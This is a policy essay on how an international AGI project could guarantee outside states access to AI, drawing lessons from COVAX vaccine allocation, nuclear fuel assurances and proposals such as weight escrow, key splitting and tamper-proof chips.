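In May 2025 WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Under its most important provision for poorer countries, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. In return, countries would quickly share the samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens that companies need to develop vaccines.

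Giving the WHO part of each week's production, instead of making it wait for earlier customers, would fix the worst weakness in COVAX's position. It would do less about export bans. The agreement recognises that emergency trade restrictions should be targeted and temporary, but does not forbid them. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025, so the agreement might not cover the country that kept back its vaccines in 2021.

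The agreement is not yet in force, and countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which they failed to do by the May 2026 deadline. In July, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that developed countries wanted companies to be able to use the genetic sequences anonymously. The WHO would then struggle to hold a company to a contract, because it would not know whether the company had used the data. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" in September. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new goal. Poorer countries still have no enforceable right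 to a share of the next vaccine, five and a half years after India's export ban.

### Why AI could run short

A factory has to make every vaccine dose, whereas a trained model can be copied at almost no cost. An AGI project might still be unable to serve everyone, because each request takes computing power and electricity, and a model that did the work of a whole law firm might need a great deal of both. A cyberattack, a power failure or the loss of a chip factory could also cause shortages for members.

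Suppose the project runs 9 million chips for members and 1 million for outside states, and a power shortage shuts down 3 million. Which users lose chips would depend on what the parties had agreed beforehand.

| Rule for a shortage | Chips for members | Chips for outside states |
|---|---|---|
| Members come first | 7 million | None |
| Everyone takes the same proportional cut | 6.3 million | 0.7 million |
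| Outside states keep a fixed minimum of 1 million | 6 million | 1 million |

Without an agreed rule, members would probably be served first, because they would run the computers. Proportional cuts would leave members with only a tenth less than if they were served first, and would keep outsiders from losing all access. Forethought's treaty text offers states in good standing a right to buy access, but that right would not determine who was served first in a shortage.

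A surplus to share may be less likely with AI than it was with vaccines. Once rich countries had offered enough doses to everyone at home who wanted them, they had little use for the rest and gave many away. Demand for AI may have no similar limit, because a spare chip could always run another experiment or design another product, and the project would want large numbers of chips for its own research. Outside states that waited for a surplus might never see one.

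A vaccinated person stays protected for some time if deliveries stop, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans needs it every day, so redirecting chips could hurt people the project already serves. The project could restore the service within minutes, though, whereas a factory needs weeks to make up for lost doses.

### Contract terms for a shortage of computing power

Most of COVAX's failures could recur if chips were scarce. Members would have first claim on the project's computers, and a host country's government could seize those on its territory in an emergency. Donors might offer only older models, or access only while members were asleep. If money for the outsiders' share came late, the project would order their chips late, behind customers who had already paid.

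For vaccines, the most useful term would have been a share reserved for COVAX in every government's contract. If each contract had required the manufacturer to send one dose in ten to COVAX from the first day, rich countries could not have pushed COVAX to the back of the queue. An AGI project could similarly reserve part of its capacity for running models for outside states, cut everyone's use by the same proportion during a shortage, and publish how much each group received. Donors could pay before the project ordered the chips. Donated access would have to last for a minimum period and include a current model, and donors would not be allowed to choose the recipients.

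India's ban is a harder case, because COVAX's contract with the Serum Institute could not bind the Indian government. For an AGI project, the host governments would have to promise not to touch the reserved share. Even then, a government with overflowing hospitals might break that promise and accept the penalty. COVAX would have been safer with factories in several countries, as Gavi now recommends. Outside states would also be safer if the project spread their reserved chips among several hosts, or if they controlled a reserve of their own, as some countries do with nuclear fuel.

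Some shortages would be within the outside countries. Vaccines were no use without refrigerators and nurses, and AI would be no use to a clinic without reliable electricity or an internet connection. The share the project reserved for outsiders could then go unused, and members might take that as a sign that outsiders did not need it. Funding for connections and training would have to begin years before the shortage.

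### Contract terms for a shortage caused by security rules

A government can also make AI scarce by forbidding its use abroad. In June 2026, the United States stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, although Anthropic had the computers to run them. The clause that kept American vaccines in the United States had a similar effect. Neither a reserved share of chips nor early payment would help an outside state that was not allowed to run the model.

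The treaty would instead have to limit the restrictions. It could list the dangers that justify withholding a model, require notice except in an emergency, and make each restriction expire after 30 days unless an independent panel renews it. It could also require the project to provide the best model that the restriction does not cover. This would have been easy in June, when Anthropic's older models kept working. A hospital could often manage with last year's model for a month, although a team defending a power grid from hackers might not.

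Outsiders would struggle to check whether a restriction was justified. Other countries could see that India had a medical emergency in 2021, but if the project claimed that its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, it might reasonably refuse to publish the evidence. The panel's members would need access to that evidence and enough expertise to judge it, and outside states would need a say in choosing the members.

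A project short of chips would also have a reason to exaggerate a model's dangers, because withholding the model from outsiders would free computing power for members. The treaty could remove this temptation by reserving the freed chips for outside states, which could use them to run older models until the restriction ended.

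## Can access be guaranteed? The record of nuclear fuel assurances

Poor countries gave up nothing to join COVAX, but under Forethought's plan, a state in good standing would have to forgo frontier training and trust the project to keep selling it the results. Since 1946, governments have tried several times to set up a similar arrangement for nuclear fuel, so that a country could do without its own enrichment plant and still be sure of fuel for its reactors.

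Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most easily, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to the 3 to 5 percent that most power reactors need. A plant that does this can also reach about 90 percent, enough for a bomb, with fairly small changes. Countries that already had enrichment plants therefore wanted few others to build them.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that no country should own such plants. Governments would hand over their civil nuclear activities and materials to an International Atomic Development Authority, as Yudin's collection *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) recounts. American officials had worked out most of the plan that spring. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that if a government seized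 the ones on its soil, its rivals would have plants too. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later that countries should ban and destroy nuclear weapons before discussing control, the reverse of Baruch's sequence. Moscow refused to give up its veto. It also objected that an Authority in which America's friends had most of the votes could interfere in the Soviet economy. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have stopped its bomb project in return for a promise, while the United States kept its bombs for a time and would always know how to build more. The Commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. Stalin might have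 rejected any plan, since his own project was well under way. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

An AGI project would face the same timing problem. Outside states would have to give up frontier training at the start but would receive most of what the project promised them later.

### Two customers who did not get their fuel

After the Baruch Plan failed, national suppliers sold nuclear fuel under contract. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, and India agreed to use no other, as President Carter later reminded Congress (*Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, The American Presidency Project).

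In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur. American heavy water had helped to run the reactor, and many in Congress thought India had broken faith. In 1978 Congress passed a law that, after a grace period, stopped nuclear exports to countries like India that kept some nuclear sites closed to international inspectors.

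Carter tried to keep the American promise. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports, voted unanimously against two shipments of nuclear fuel to India (Brzezinski, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Carter overrode the commission and authorized almost 40 tonnes (Carter, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, 1980). The House of Representatives then voted 298 to 97 to stop him (League of Conservation Voters, *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India*), and the fuel could go only because the Senate disagreed. Even so, only one of the two shipments arrived.

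India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament in October 1982 that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement. The debate, printed in the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), shows that this argument had achieved little. Washington had suggested that France take over as supplier on the same terms, but France wanted safeguards to continue after the agreement ended in 1993. One member, Piloo Mody, called it "somewhat childish" to keep insisting on the agreement and urged the government to arrange a domestic supply. French fuel did not arrive until May 1983. Even then, India may not have been safe from American pressure. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief against India's position, argued that the United States could still suspend deliveries through France.

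Iran tried to protect itself by becoming a part owner. In 1975, under the Shah, it took an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, an enrichment company that France had founded with other European countries. Iran lent about $1 billion towards the plant and could buy a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the Shah's reactors, stopped paying and asked for its money back. France and Iran argued until 1991, when France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion, including interest. By then Iran also wanted uranium, but France said the contract had expired. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium.

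Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that Iran must enrich its own uranium. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Iran had cancelled the reactors that needed the fuel and was secretly buying enrichment technology before the dispute ended. But the case shows that a foreign shareholder may be unable to collect the product. A government that bought shares in Bostrom's AGI Corp could face the same problem.

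### Four assurances

Iran's secret enrichment program came to light in 2002. The next year Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called for all enrichment to take place under multinational control, with supplies assured for legitimate users (quoted in International Peace Institute, 2010). Governments did not adopt his proposal, but from 2009 to 2011 they approved or set up four smaller schemes.

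| Scheme | Size | Cost and funders | Who decides on release | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA fuel bank | 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor or refuel it three times | About $150 million, from governments and a private charity | IAEA Director General | Kazakhstan |
| Russian reserve | 120 tonnes, enough to fill two large reactors | Worth $250–300 million; Russia pays | IAEA Director General | Angarsk, Siberia |
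| American reserve | 230 tonnes, about six refuellings | Surplus weapons uranium, part of which paid for the processing | US Energy Department, with the State Department's agreement | United States |
| British guarantee | No stock | Little or nothing | Supplier's government, if the IAEA confirms the buyer is eligible | None |

As far as public records show, no government has drawn on any of the three stocks or invoked the British guarantee. The stocks are also small. By their owners' estimates, the three together could refuel 15 large reactors once, with each refuelling replacing a third of a reactor's fuel. The world had 440 reactors in 2011.

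The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, helped fund the bank in Kazakhstan by offering $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments contributed another $100 million. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, the United States pledged $50 million, the European Union $32 million, and Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway the rest. The bank received its uranium in late 2019, nine years after the IAEA's Board of Governors approved it.

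A country can buy from this bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get uranium any other way. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA, and the agency's latest report must have found no diversion of nuclear material there. The IAEA's Board of Governors must have no open question about the country's compliance. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank, so the scheme insures it against a fuel shortage but not against higher prices.

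The conditions at Angarsk are similar, and buyers pay the market price. The Director General can order a release without asking Russia or the Board. This matters because the Board might include the governments that cut off the buyer's supply. Yudin reports that negotiators needed almost three years to settle such details.

The American government kept much more control over its own reserve. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2011), a foreign buyer must go through an American company and show that normal market options have failed. The buyer also needs "good nonproliferation credentials", which the notice doesn't define. An Energy Department committee makes a recommendation, the State Department must agree, and the exporter needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to license fuel for India's Tarapur plant. The United States could therefore deny a buyer fuel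 from the reserve as it did India, even though the reserve is meant to prevent such denials.

The British guarantee is a contract between a supplier state, a recipient and the IAEA, in which the supplier promises not to interrupt enrichment for political reasons. The model agreement, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), lasts up to three years and lets the supplier suspend exports where its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require this. Those standards include domestic legislation, and the text does not limit them to laws in force at signature, so the 1978 American law would probably have counted as a valid excuse. The parties settle disputes by negotiation unless they agree otherwise. Cole Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, concedes that no court could punish a supplier that broke its promise.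 He thinks the IAEA's certificate would still help, because a supplier that refused a certified customer would expose its decision as purely political.

### Why many developing states objected

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In the same treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. Several of the early fuel proposals asked these countries to give up enrichment too, while countries that already had enrichment plants would keep them. Yudin writes that some governments suspected suppliers of wanting to form a cartel, and feared new discrimination in addition to the existing division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

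Customer countries' fear of permanent dependence was reasonable. If ten countries enrich uranium and everyone else promises not to, the ten keep the skills, the profits and the power to refuse supply, and no customer can become a supplier. In 2010 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, rejected attempts to use the alleged "sensitivity" of peaceful nuclear technologies as a reason to discourage them.

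Richer countries did not want to give up the right to enrich uranium either. Canada and Australia were among the countries that told the IAEA they would not renounce enrichment, along with Argentina, South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The founding agreement of the International Uranium Enrichment Center, a Russian company at Angarsk in which other countries can buy shares, originally excluded states with their own enrichment plants. The company's founders, Russia and Kazakhstan, removed that clause shortly before signing.

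The Board of Governors approved the Russian reserve in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela against. A year later it approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, attributes the change partly to American lobbying and partly to new members replacing some of the strongest opponents. The plan's wording probably helped too. It said that a right to the bank's fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to develop a national fuel cycle, and that members' existing rights "shall remain intact".

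Supporters of the bank therefore got their guarantee by dropping the requirement that countries renounce enrichment. They now hope countries will choose not to enrich because buying fuel is cheaper and safe enough. Harvey points out that a country that wants enrichment for prestige, or to be able to make weapons later, is still as free to pursue it as before. An AGI project could not make the same concession, because its safety case depends on nobody else training frontier models.

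The United Arab Emirates accepted something close to the original bargain. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, and it later opened four large reactors. It can ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms. It also had several possible sources of fuel, which made its promise much less risky than a promise to rely on a single AI project.

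### A stock that does not spoil

A fuel guarantee is more believable if it is backed by a physical stock, the criteria for releasing fuel are fixed in advance, someone other than the supplier makes the decision, and the stock is held outside the supplier's reach. Only the fuel bank in Kazakhstan comes close to meeting all four conditions.

A stock is valuable because it already exists when a dispute starts. Enriched uranium stored in 2019 will be as good in 2039. An AI model can also be stored for twenty years, but newer models will have surpassed it by then. At the pace Mozilla estimates, the newest model will handle tasks about 20 times as long as those a model stored two years earlier can handle. The project could add each new model to a reserve, but it would presumably stop once it had cut the country off. Like an old open model, the stored one would still do routine work but would be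 little help against rivals with newer models.

Neither stored uranium nor model weights are usable by themselves. The fuel banks hold uranium as a chemical compound that factories must convert and then shape into fuel for a particular reactor, and none of the four schemes guarantees that work. Model weights need computers to run, so an AI reserve would consist mostly of chips. These cost far more than the disks that hold the weights, and they lose value while idle. The reserve's managers could rent the chips out in normal times and reclaim them in an emergency.

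The number of chips an AI reserve needs depends on how many countries lose access at once. Fuel cutoffs have usually hit one country at a time, so a fuel bank that can fill one reactor gives every possible customer some protection. The June 2026 directive, however, suspended access for every foreigner on the same day. Suppose a reserve has 100,000 chips and running one copy of a good model takes 64. A single country that was cut off could run about 1,560 copies, but if 150 countries were cut off together and shared the chips equally, each could run only 10.

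The reserve would also have to work quickly. Operators refuel a typical reactor every 12 to 18 months, and India could negotiate for years while Tarapur ran at reduced power on the fuel it had. A hospital that uses AI through an API would lose it within minutes if the provider cut off access. If the hospital had to wait for officials to review an application and sign a supply contract, it would need staff who could still do the work themselves. A country would be safer if the reserve took over automatically and officials checked the country's eligibility afterwards.

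### Criteria and the person who applies them

The fuel banks can use fairly clear criteria because inspectors have been counting uranium for decades. They compare a country's records with the material they find, and the IAEA publishes a conclusion every year. The rule about open questions before the Board still leaves some room for politics. Harvey thinks a majority of the 35 members would reject a spurious accusation. But a majority could also leave a doubtful one unresolved, and the country would be ineligible until the Board resolved it.

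An AI reserve could apply a comparable test by checking whether the country has trained a model above the legal limit without permission. Large training runs need so many chips and so much power that inspectors could probably detect most of them, although no such inspection system has a long record like the IAEA's. It would be harder to judge how a country used the project's models. A reactor operator can do little with fuel rods except make electricity, whereas a ministry could use the same model to plan vaccinations or a cyberattack. The project would want to refuse a country that misused its models, but any rule broad enough to cover misuse might also give it an excuse to cut off a country for political reasons. The treaty could reduce this risk by naming the prohibited uses and keeping basic services running during an investigation.

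Whoever decides whether a country qualifies for access should not work for the project. India and the United States each believed that the other had broken the Tarapur fuel agreement, and no neutral official had the power to decide between them. The IAEA's Director General now has that role for two of the reserve fuel stocks. He isn't wholly independent, since the Board appoints him and large contributors like the United States have influence over the agency, but he would have to explain why he refused fuel to a country that met the published criteria.

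The IAEA Director General's authority over the Angarsk fuel reserve still depends on Russia. Under the agreement, Russian officials must issue the export permits and deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA. If they refused, the Director General could only complain. For AI, whoever decides on access would need to be able to start the service without the project's help, perhaps by holding the keys to model weights that the project had placed in escrow.

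### Out of the supplier's reach

Kazakhstan mines a lot of uranium but does not enrich it commercially, so it has little reason to protect an enrichment cartel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* explains that the IAEA owns and controls the uranium, while Kazakhstan operates the bank under its own safety laws. But Kazakhstan is landlocked. According to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, the IAEA hired a Rosatom subsidiary to carry uranium to and from the bank across Russian territory. A country that had quarrelled with Moscow might need China to let its fuel through instead.

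Data can leave Kazakhstan more easily than uranium can, but American export law could still apply to an AI reserve held abroad. The reserve would need operators willing to resist an American order, spare parts, and chips that their maker could not disable remotely. Unlike uranium in a steel cylinder, which needs no repairs from its supplier, a data center would slowly wear out without new chips.

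A reserve's location protects it better against legal action than against force. The United States could probably seize or bomb the warehouse in Kazakhstan, but the political damage would far outweigh the value of 90 tonnes of uranium. An AGI project that could secretly disable any computer in the world might avoid such damage.

### Insurance without a market

The fuel industry doubted that anyone would need these reserves. Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association said in World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* that competition was strong and that every possible supplier was very unlikely to deny a country fuel at once. His colleague John Ritch asked why governments that had refused fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA.

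Ukraine's experience supports Kidd's view. The country once bought nearly all its fuel from Russia and owned a tenth of the Russian enrichment company at Angarsk. In the 2000s it began testing fuel from the American company Westinghouse in its Soviet-designed reactors. It bought more after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and dropped Russian fuel altogether after the 2022 invasion. It did this without using any of the reserves, but it needed a rival supplier and years to make that supplier's fuel work.

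The lack of orders from the fuel banks is therefore weak evidence about how a reserve would work under a monopoly. The reserves may have deterred cutoffs, but it is at least as likely that customers did not need them because they could buy elsewhere. A country cut off by the only AGI project could use a reserve to keep its services running and open models for some tasks, but it would eventually need the project to restore access.

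A treaty could give such a country a fallback closer to the one the fuel banks left intact. If a neutral arbiter found that the project had wrongly cut the country off, the ban on frontier training would no longer apply to it, and the members would have to sell it chips. Its threat to train its own model would be more serious if several countries could pool their chips and train one together. But this provision would also undermine the reason for a monopoly, since one political quarrel could restart the race the project was meant to end.

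## What would have to be shared: outputs, capability, weights or decisions?

People use "benefit sharing" to mean both sharing what an AGI project produces and sharing its model. A country that received a new medicine from the project every year would be healthier, but it could still lose access to the AI that ran its hospitals. A copy of the model would protect the hospitals better, but it might also help someone design a virus, and the project could never take the copy back.

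GovAI divides benefit sharing into three types: governments or companies could share the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the income from AI. Some people support sharing because they want faster growth and better services in poor countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves, which GovAI calls technological self-determination. Governments with frontier AI may share to win allies, help their companies sell abroad, or persuade other states to accept safety rules.

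Money or cheap API access could help a state's economy grow a lot, but self-determination also requires chips and skills, and perhaps model weights. A government that shares to win allies has a reason to choose something it can withdraw, because the recipient must then keep cooperating to keep the benefit. GovAI warns that a powerful state could even restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

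### Eight things a project could share

GovAI's "access" category includes both API access, which the supplier can cut off, and published weights, which it can't recall. The table separates them because this difference matters for judging dependence. It also adds finished products and decision rights, which GovAI suggests as a further form of sharing. Restricted API access means a weaker model or one with some functions blocked, while full API access means the same models that members use. The table's answers assume an ordinary treaty with no special technical safeguards.

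| Form of sharing | Can the project take it back? | Does it help the recipient do without the project? | Does it give a say in the project? | What danger does it add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments only | Only if the recipient can buy alternatives | No | Very little |
| Finished products, such as medicines | Future deliveries, but not published designs | Yes, for products the recipient can make itself | No | Little, for most products |
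| Restricted API access | Yes, at once | No | No | Some misuse |
| Full API access | Yes, at once | Slightly, if the recipient trains its own model on the answers | No | More misuse, and easier copying |
| Compute on the recipient's soil | Not easily, but it can refuse replacements | Yes, if the recipient also has a model and engineers | No | Secret training or dangerous use |
| Training and staff | It can recall staff, but not skills | Yes, slowly, if trained people stay | No | Spread of know-how |
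| Model weights | No, but it can withhold newer models | Yes, if the recipient has enough chips | No | Theft, removal of safeguards and permanent spread |
| Decision rights | Depends on the treaty | Not by themselves | Yes | Little directly |

GovAI points out that money is flexible, because a government can spend it on AI or on clean water. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology is often a better way to help, partly because foreign aid tends to come with conditions. Money would also buy less under a monopoly. Under Forethought's plan, for example, an outside state could not spend its dividend on frontier chips. Promises of money also have a poor record. GovAI notes that only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

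The project could share finished products as goods or as designs, and designs would leave other states less dependent on it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from other doctors for more than three generations. Their patients benefited, but medical practice as a whole changed only after a Flemish surgeon showed a similar instrument in public in 1723. Volvo let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt for free. Much like API customers, the Chamberlens' patients received the service but could not get the tool. If the project published a drug's formula and taught others how to make it, a factory in Dhaka could keep producing the drug after a quarrel with the project.

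Suppliers already offer different kinds of access to different customers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the public got Fable 5 back after the June 2026 cutoff, but only a pre-approved group got Mythos 5. The European Commission was still asking for Mythos on 1 July and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) suggests that this could become a system where countries receive different versions of the same American models. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* objects that Washington could grant or remove it at will.

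Full API access would give outsiders a better service, but the project could cut it off just as quickly. Access can also be too expensive for people in poor countries. According to GovAI, a ChatGPT Plus account cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. A year's subscription at that price would take 21 percent of the average income in a country where that income is $1,145 a year. The project could charge less in poor countries, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

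Chips on a country's own soil are harder to withdraw, but GovAI points out that AI resources depend on one another. A ministry gains very little from 10,000 chips if it has nobody who can run them. Skills are even harder to take back, but the people who have them may leave. GovAI cites a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, notes that the White House has not suggested that its partners will be able to train frontier-scale models on their own soil, with a partial exception for the Gulf states.

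Holding the weights is the closest a country can get to owning the technology. ORF Middle East reports that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of two V4 models under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change them. A state that held weights like these would have a stronger position in its next negotiation, as in the earlier bargaining example.

A vote on the project's decisions might help to prevent a cutoff, depending on the voting rules, but it would not keep a hospital running during one.

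### Putting weights in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral agent holds something valuable and hands it over only if an agreed event occurs. Businesses have long used escrow for software. A company that writes a bank's payment system may leave the source code with an agent, who gives it to the bank if the company goes bankrupt. An AGI project could do something similar for outside states:

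1. Whenever the project releases a model, it gives the agent a copy of the weights and the software needed to run them.
2. The agent runs the copy and compares its answers with those of the public service, to check that the project has not deposited a damaged or weaker model.
3. If a country loses access, a neutral official decides whether the project has broken the treaty.
4. If it has, the agent either sends the weights to the country or runs the model for it.

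At the last step, sending the weights would make the country more independent, but would carry all the dangers of spreading them. If the agent ran the model instead, the weights would stay in one place, but the country would depend on the agent. Like any AI reserve, the agent would also need plenty of chips and protection from the lead state's orders.

There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer depositing its weights for foreign governments in this way. Outside states would have to trust the agent to act even when the project's members were angry with them, and the project would have to trust the agent's security, because each copy in escrow gives spies another one to steal.

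A stricter rule would stop a developer from using a new model at all until other states had received it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building this rule into chips. They think this would be technically difficult without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow agent.

### Splitting the key among several states

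Escrow depends heavily on one agent. The project could instead encrypt the weights and divide the digital key needed to use them among several states. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 42, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. The project chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as *y* = 42 + 5*x*, and secretly gives each state one point on the line: (1, 47), (2, 52) or (3, 57). Any two states can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 42. One state alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require more states to agree, the project uses a curve that takes more points to determine. Real systems apply the same idea with far larger numbers and a special kind of arithmetic.

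The number of shares needed to unlock the weights affects how easily states can steal them or block their release. If nine states hold one share each and *k* shares are needed, any *k* states can release the weights improperly, and any 10 − *k* can block a proper release.

| Shares needed, out of nine | States that could release the weights improperly | States that could block a proper release |
|---|---|---|
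| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |

The last two columns always add up to ten, so making the weights harder to steal would also make them easier to withhold. MacAskill suggests that two-thirds of the nine founders should have to agree, which corresponds to a threshold of six shares. That threshold would protect the other founders but do little for an outside state, which would hold no share and would need six foreign governments to side with it.

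Outside states could hold shares too. If three of them joined the nine founders and it took ten of the twelve shares to unlock a new model, the founders could not use the model without the consent of at least one outsider. This would be a real decision right, but it would only let outsiders block decisions. It would not let them make the project do something they might need, such as restore their access.

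Organizations already split keys to protect passwords and digital money. The method works less well for AI because the states have to decrypt the weights before anyone can run the model. Whoever controls the computer at that point could copy the weights and would not need the other states' permission again. Computers can do some calculations on data that stays encrypted, but this is still far too slow for a frontier model. The states would therefore have to decrypt the weights inside hardware that none of them could open.

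### Chips that run a model privately within agreed limits

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe hardware of this kind, which they call flexHEG. A project could use it to place a model in another country without giving that country the weights:

1. A manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case, along with a second processor that checks everything going in and out.
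2. Each sealed device has its own secret key. The project encrypts the weights so that only the devices it has chosen can read them, and sends the encrypted file to the recipient.
3. A hospital sends its questions to the device in encrypted form. The project can't see the questions, and the hospital can't see the weights.
4. The second processor enforces the agreed limits. It can keep the model's safeguards on, block further training and keep the weights from leaving the approved devices.
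5. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secrets. It can also ruin the chip by blowing a large number of tiny fuses.

Petrie and colleagues write that one state could give another "irrevocable private black box access" to a model in this way. This would be much better for outsiders than an API. A finance ministry could plan a devaluation without revealing it to the project, and the project could not end the service by closing an account.

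But the access would be irrevocable only with the right settings. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or so or stop working, which would give an off-switch to anyone who could withhold the update. The design could also require a license that expires. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable off-switch, because a device's owner could block any shutdown command.

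Aarne and Petrie propose ways to limit this power. A device could keep running with a license from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. The United States could not then shut down Kenya's hospitals if Japan was still willing to sign a license. Devices could also permit some work forever, such as running a model that certain authorities had once approved as safe.

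These protections for the recipient would make the weights less secure. A device that never needs an update will keep running after someone discovers a flaw in its defenses. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to break into only one device to extract a powerful model, and a government that hosted thousands of these devices could try for years in private. They expect some inspections would still be necessary.

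When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the complete flexHEG design was only a proposal, but some of its parts existed. Nvidia's chips could encrypt data during processing and prove certain facts about their own security. These features did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, as large models require, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support such jobs. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of flexHEG was feasible, but thought that a very high standard of physical security could take several years.

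Outside states would also have to trust the people who designed and made the devices. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. To guard against hidden flaws, they propose public designs, monitored factories and detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand. Two rival blocs could also each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results. A country in neither bloc would then have to trust only that the blocs were not colluding. These measures might be convincing if the United States and China both took part. If one consortium made all the chips, outsiders would have much less reason to believe that the devices had no hidden off-switch.

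Even perfect hardware could not detect what people intended to do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same at the level of the chip whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The project might block all such searches, but the recipient would then lose a tool it needed for its own defense.

### Why safety and independence conflict

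The project's control over its API makes the API safer but also makes outside states dependent on the project. If researchers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the project could change or withdraw the API within minutes. It could use the same control to punish a country for a vote at the UN. A country that held the weights would be safe from this punishment, but the project could not make it install a safety fix.

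A project that took safety seriously would therefore have good reasons to refuse to share weights, limit access to chips and keep its training methods secret, even if it wished outsiders well. GovAI points out that misuse could cause harm across borders and poorer countries would have fewer resources to respond. It also cites models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes a race more intense, because a state that has almost caught up may decide to compete after all. A state with chips, engineers and good weights to start from could also break the ban on frontier training much more easily.

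Outside states can answer that the danger of sharing weights depends on the model. An AGI project could adopt the diffusion rule's exemption and share the weights of any model no more capable than the best one already published. This would add little risk, but outside states would gain less than it seems, because the ban on frontier training would keep the capability limit from rising much.

Narrow models could do more to ease the conflict. GovAI thinks that applications for particular tasks in health care, farming and public services raise fewer security concerns than general-purpose systems. A model that only reads chest X-rays would be of little use to a hacker. The project could give away such a model's weights, and a small country could run it on a few chips indefinitely. A few dozen such models might cover many of a country's essential services. They would not match a general model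 on unusual problems or defend a power grid from a new kind of attack, but the country could get through a cutoff without closing its clinics. If a project refused to share even these models, safety would be a poor excuse, and outsiders could reasonably suspect it of protecting its income or influence.

The entrepreneur Ren Ito argues in *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* (2026) that the ability to choose and combine many models matters more to countries than owning one. This is sensible advice in a market with several suppliers. If there were only one, outside states would have no comparable alternatives, and so a stronger reason to want weights of their own.

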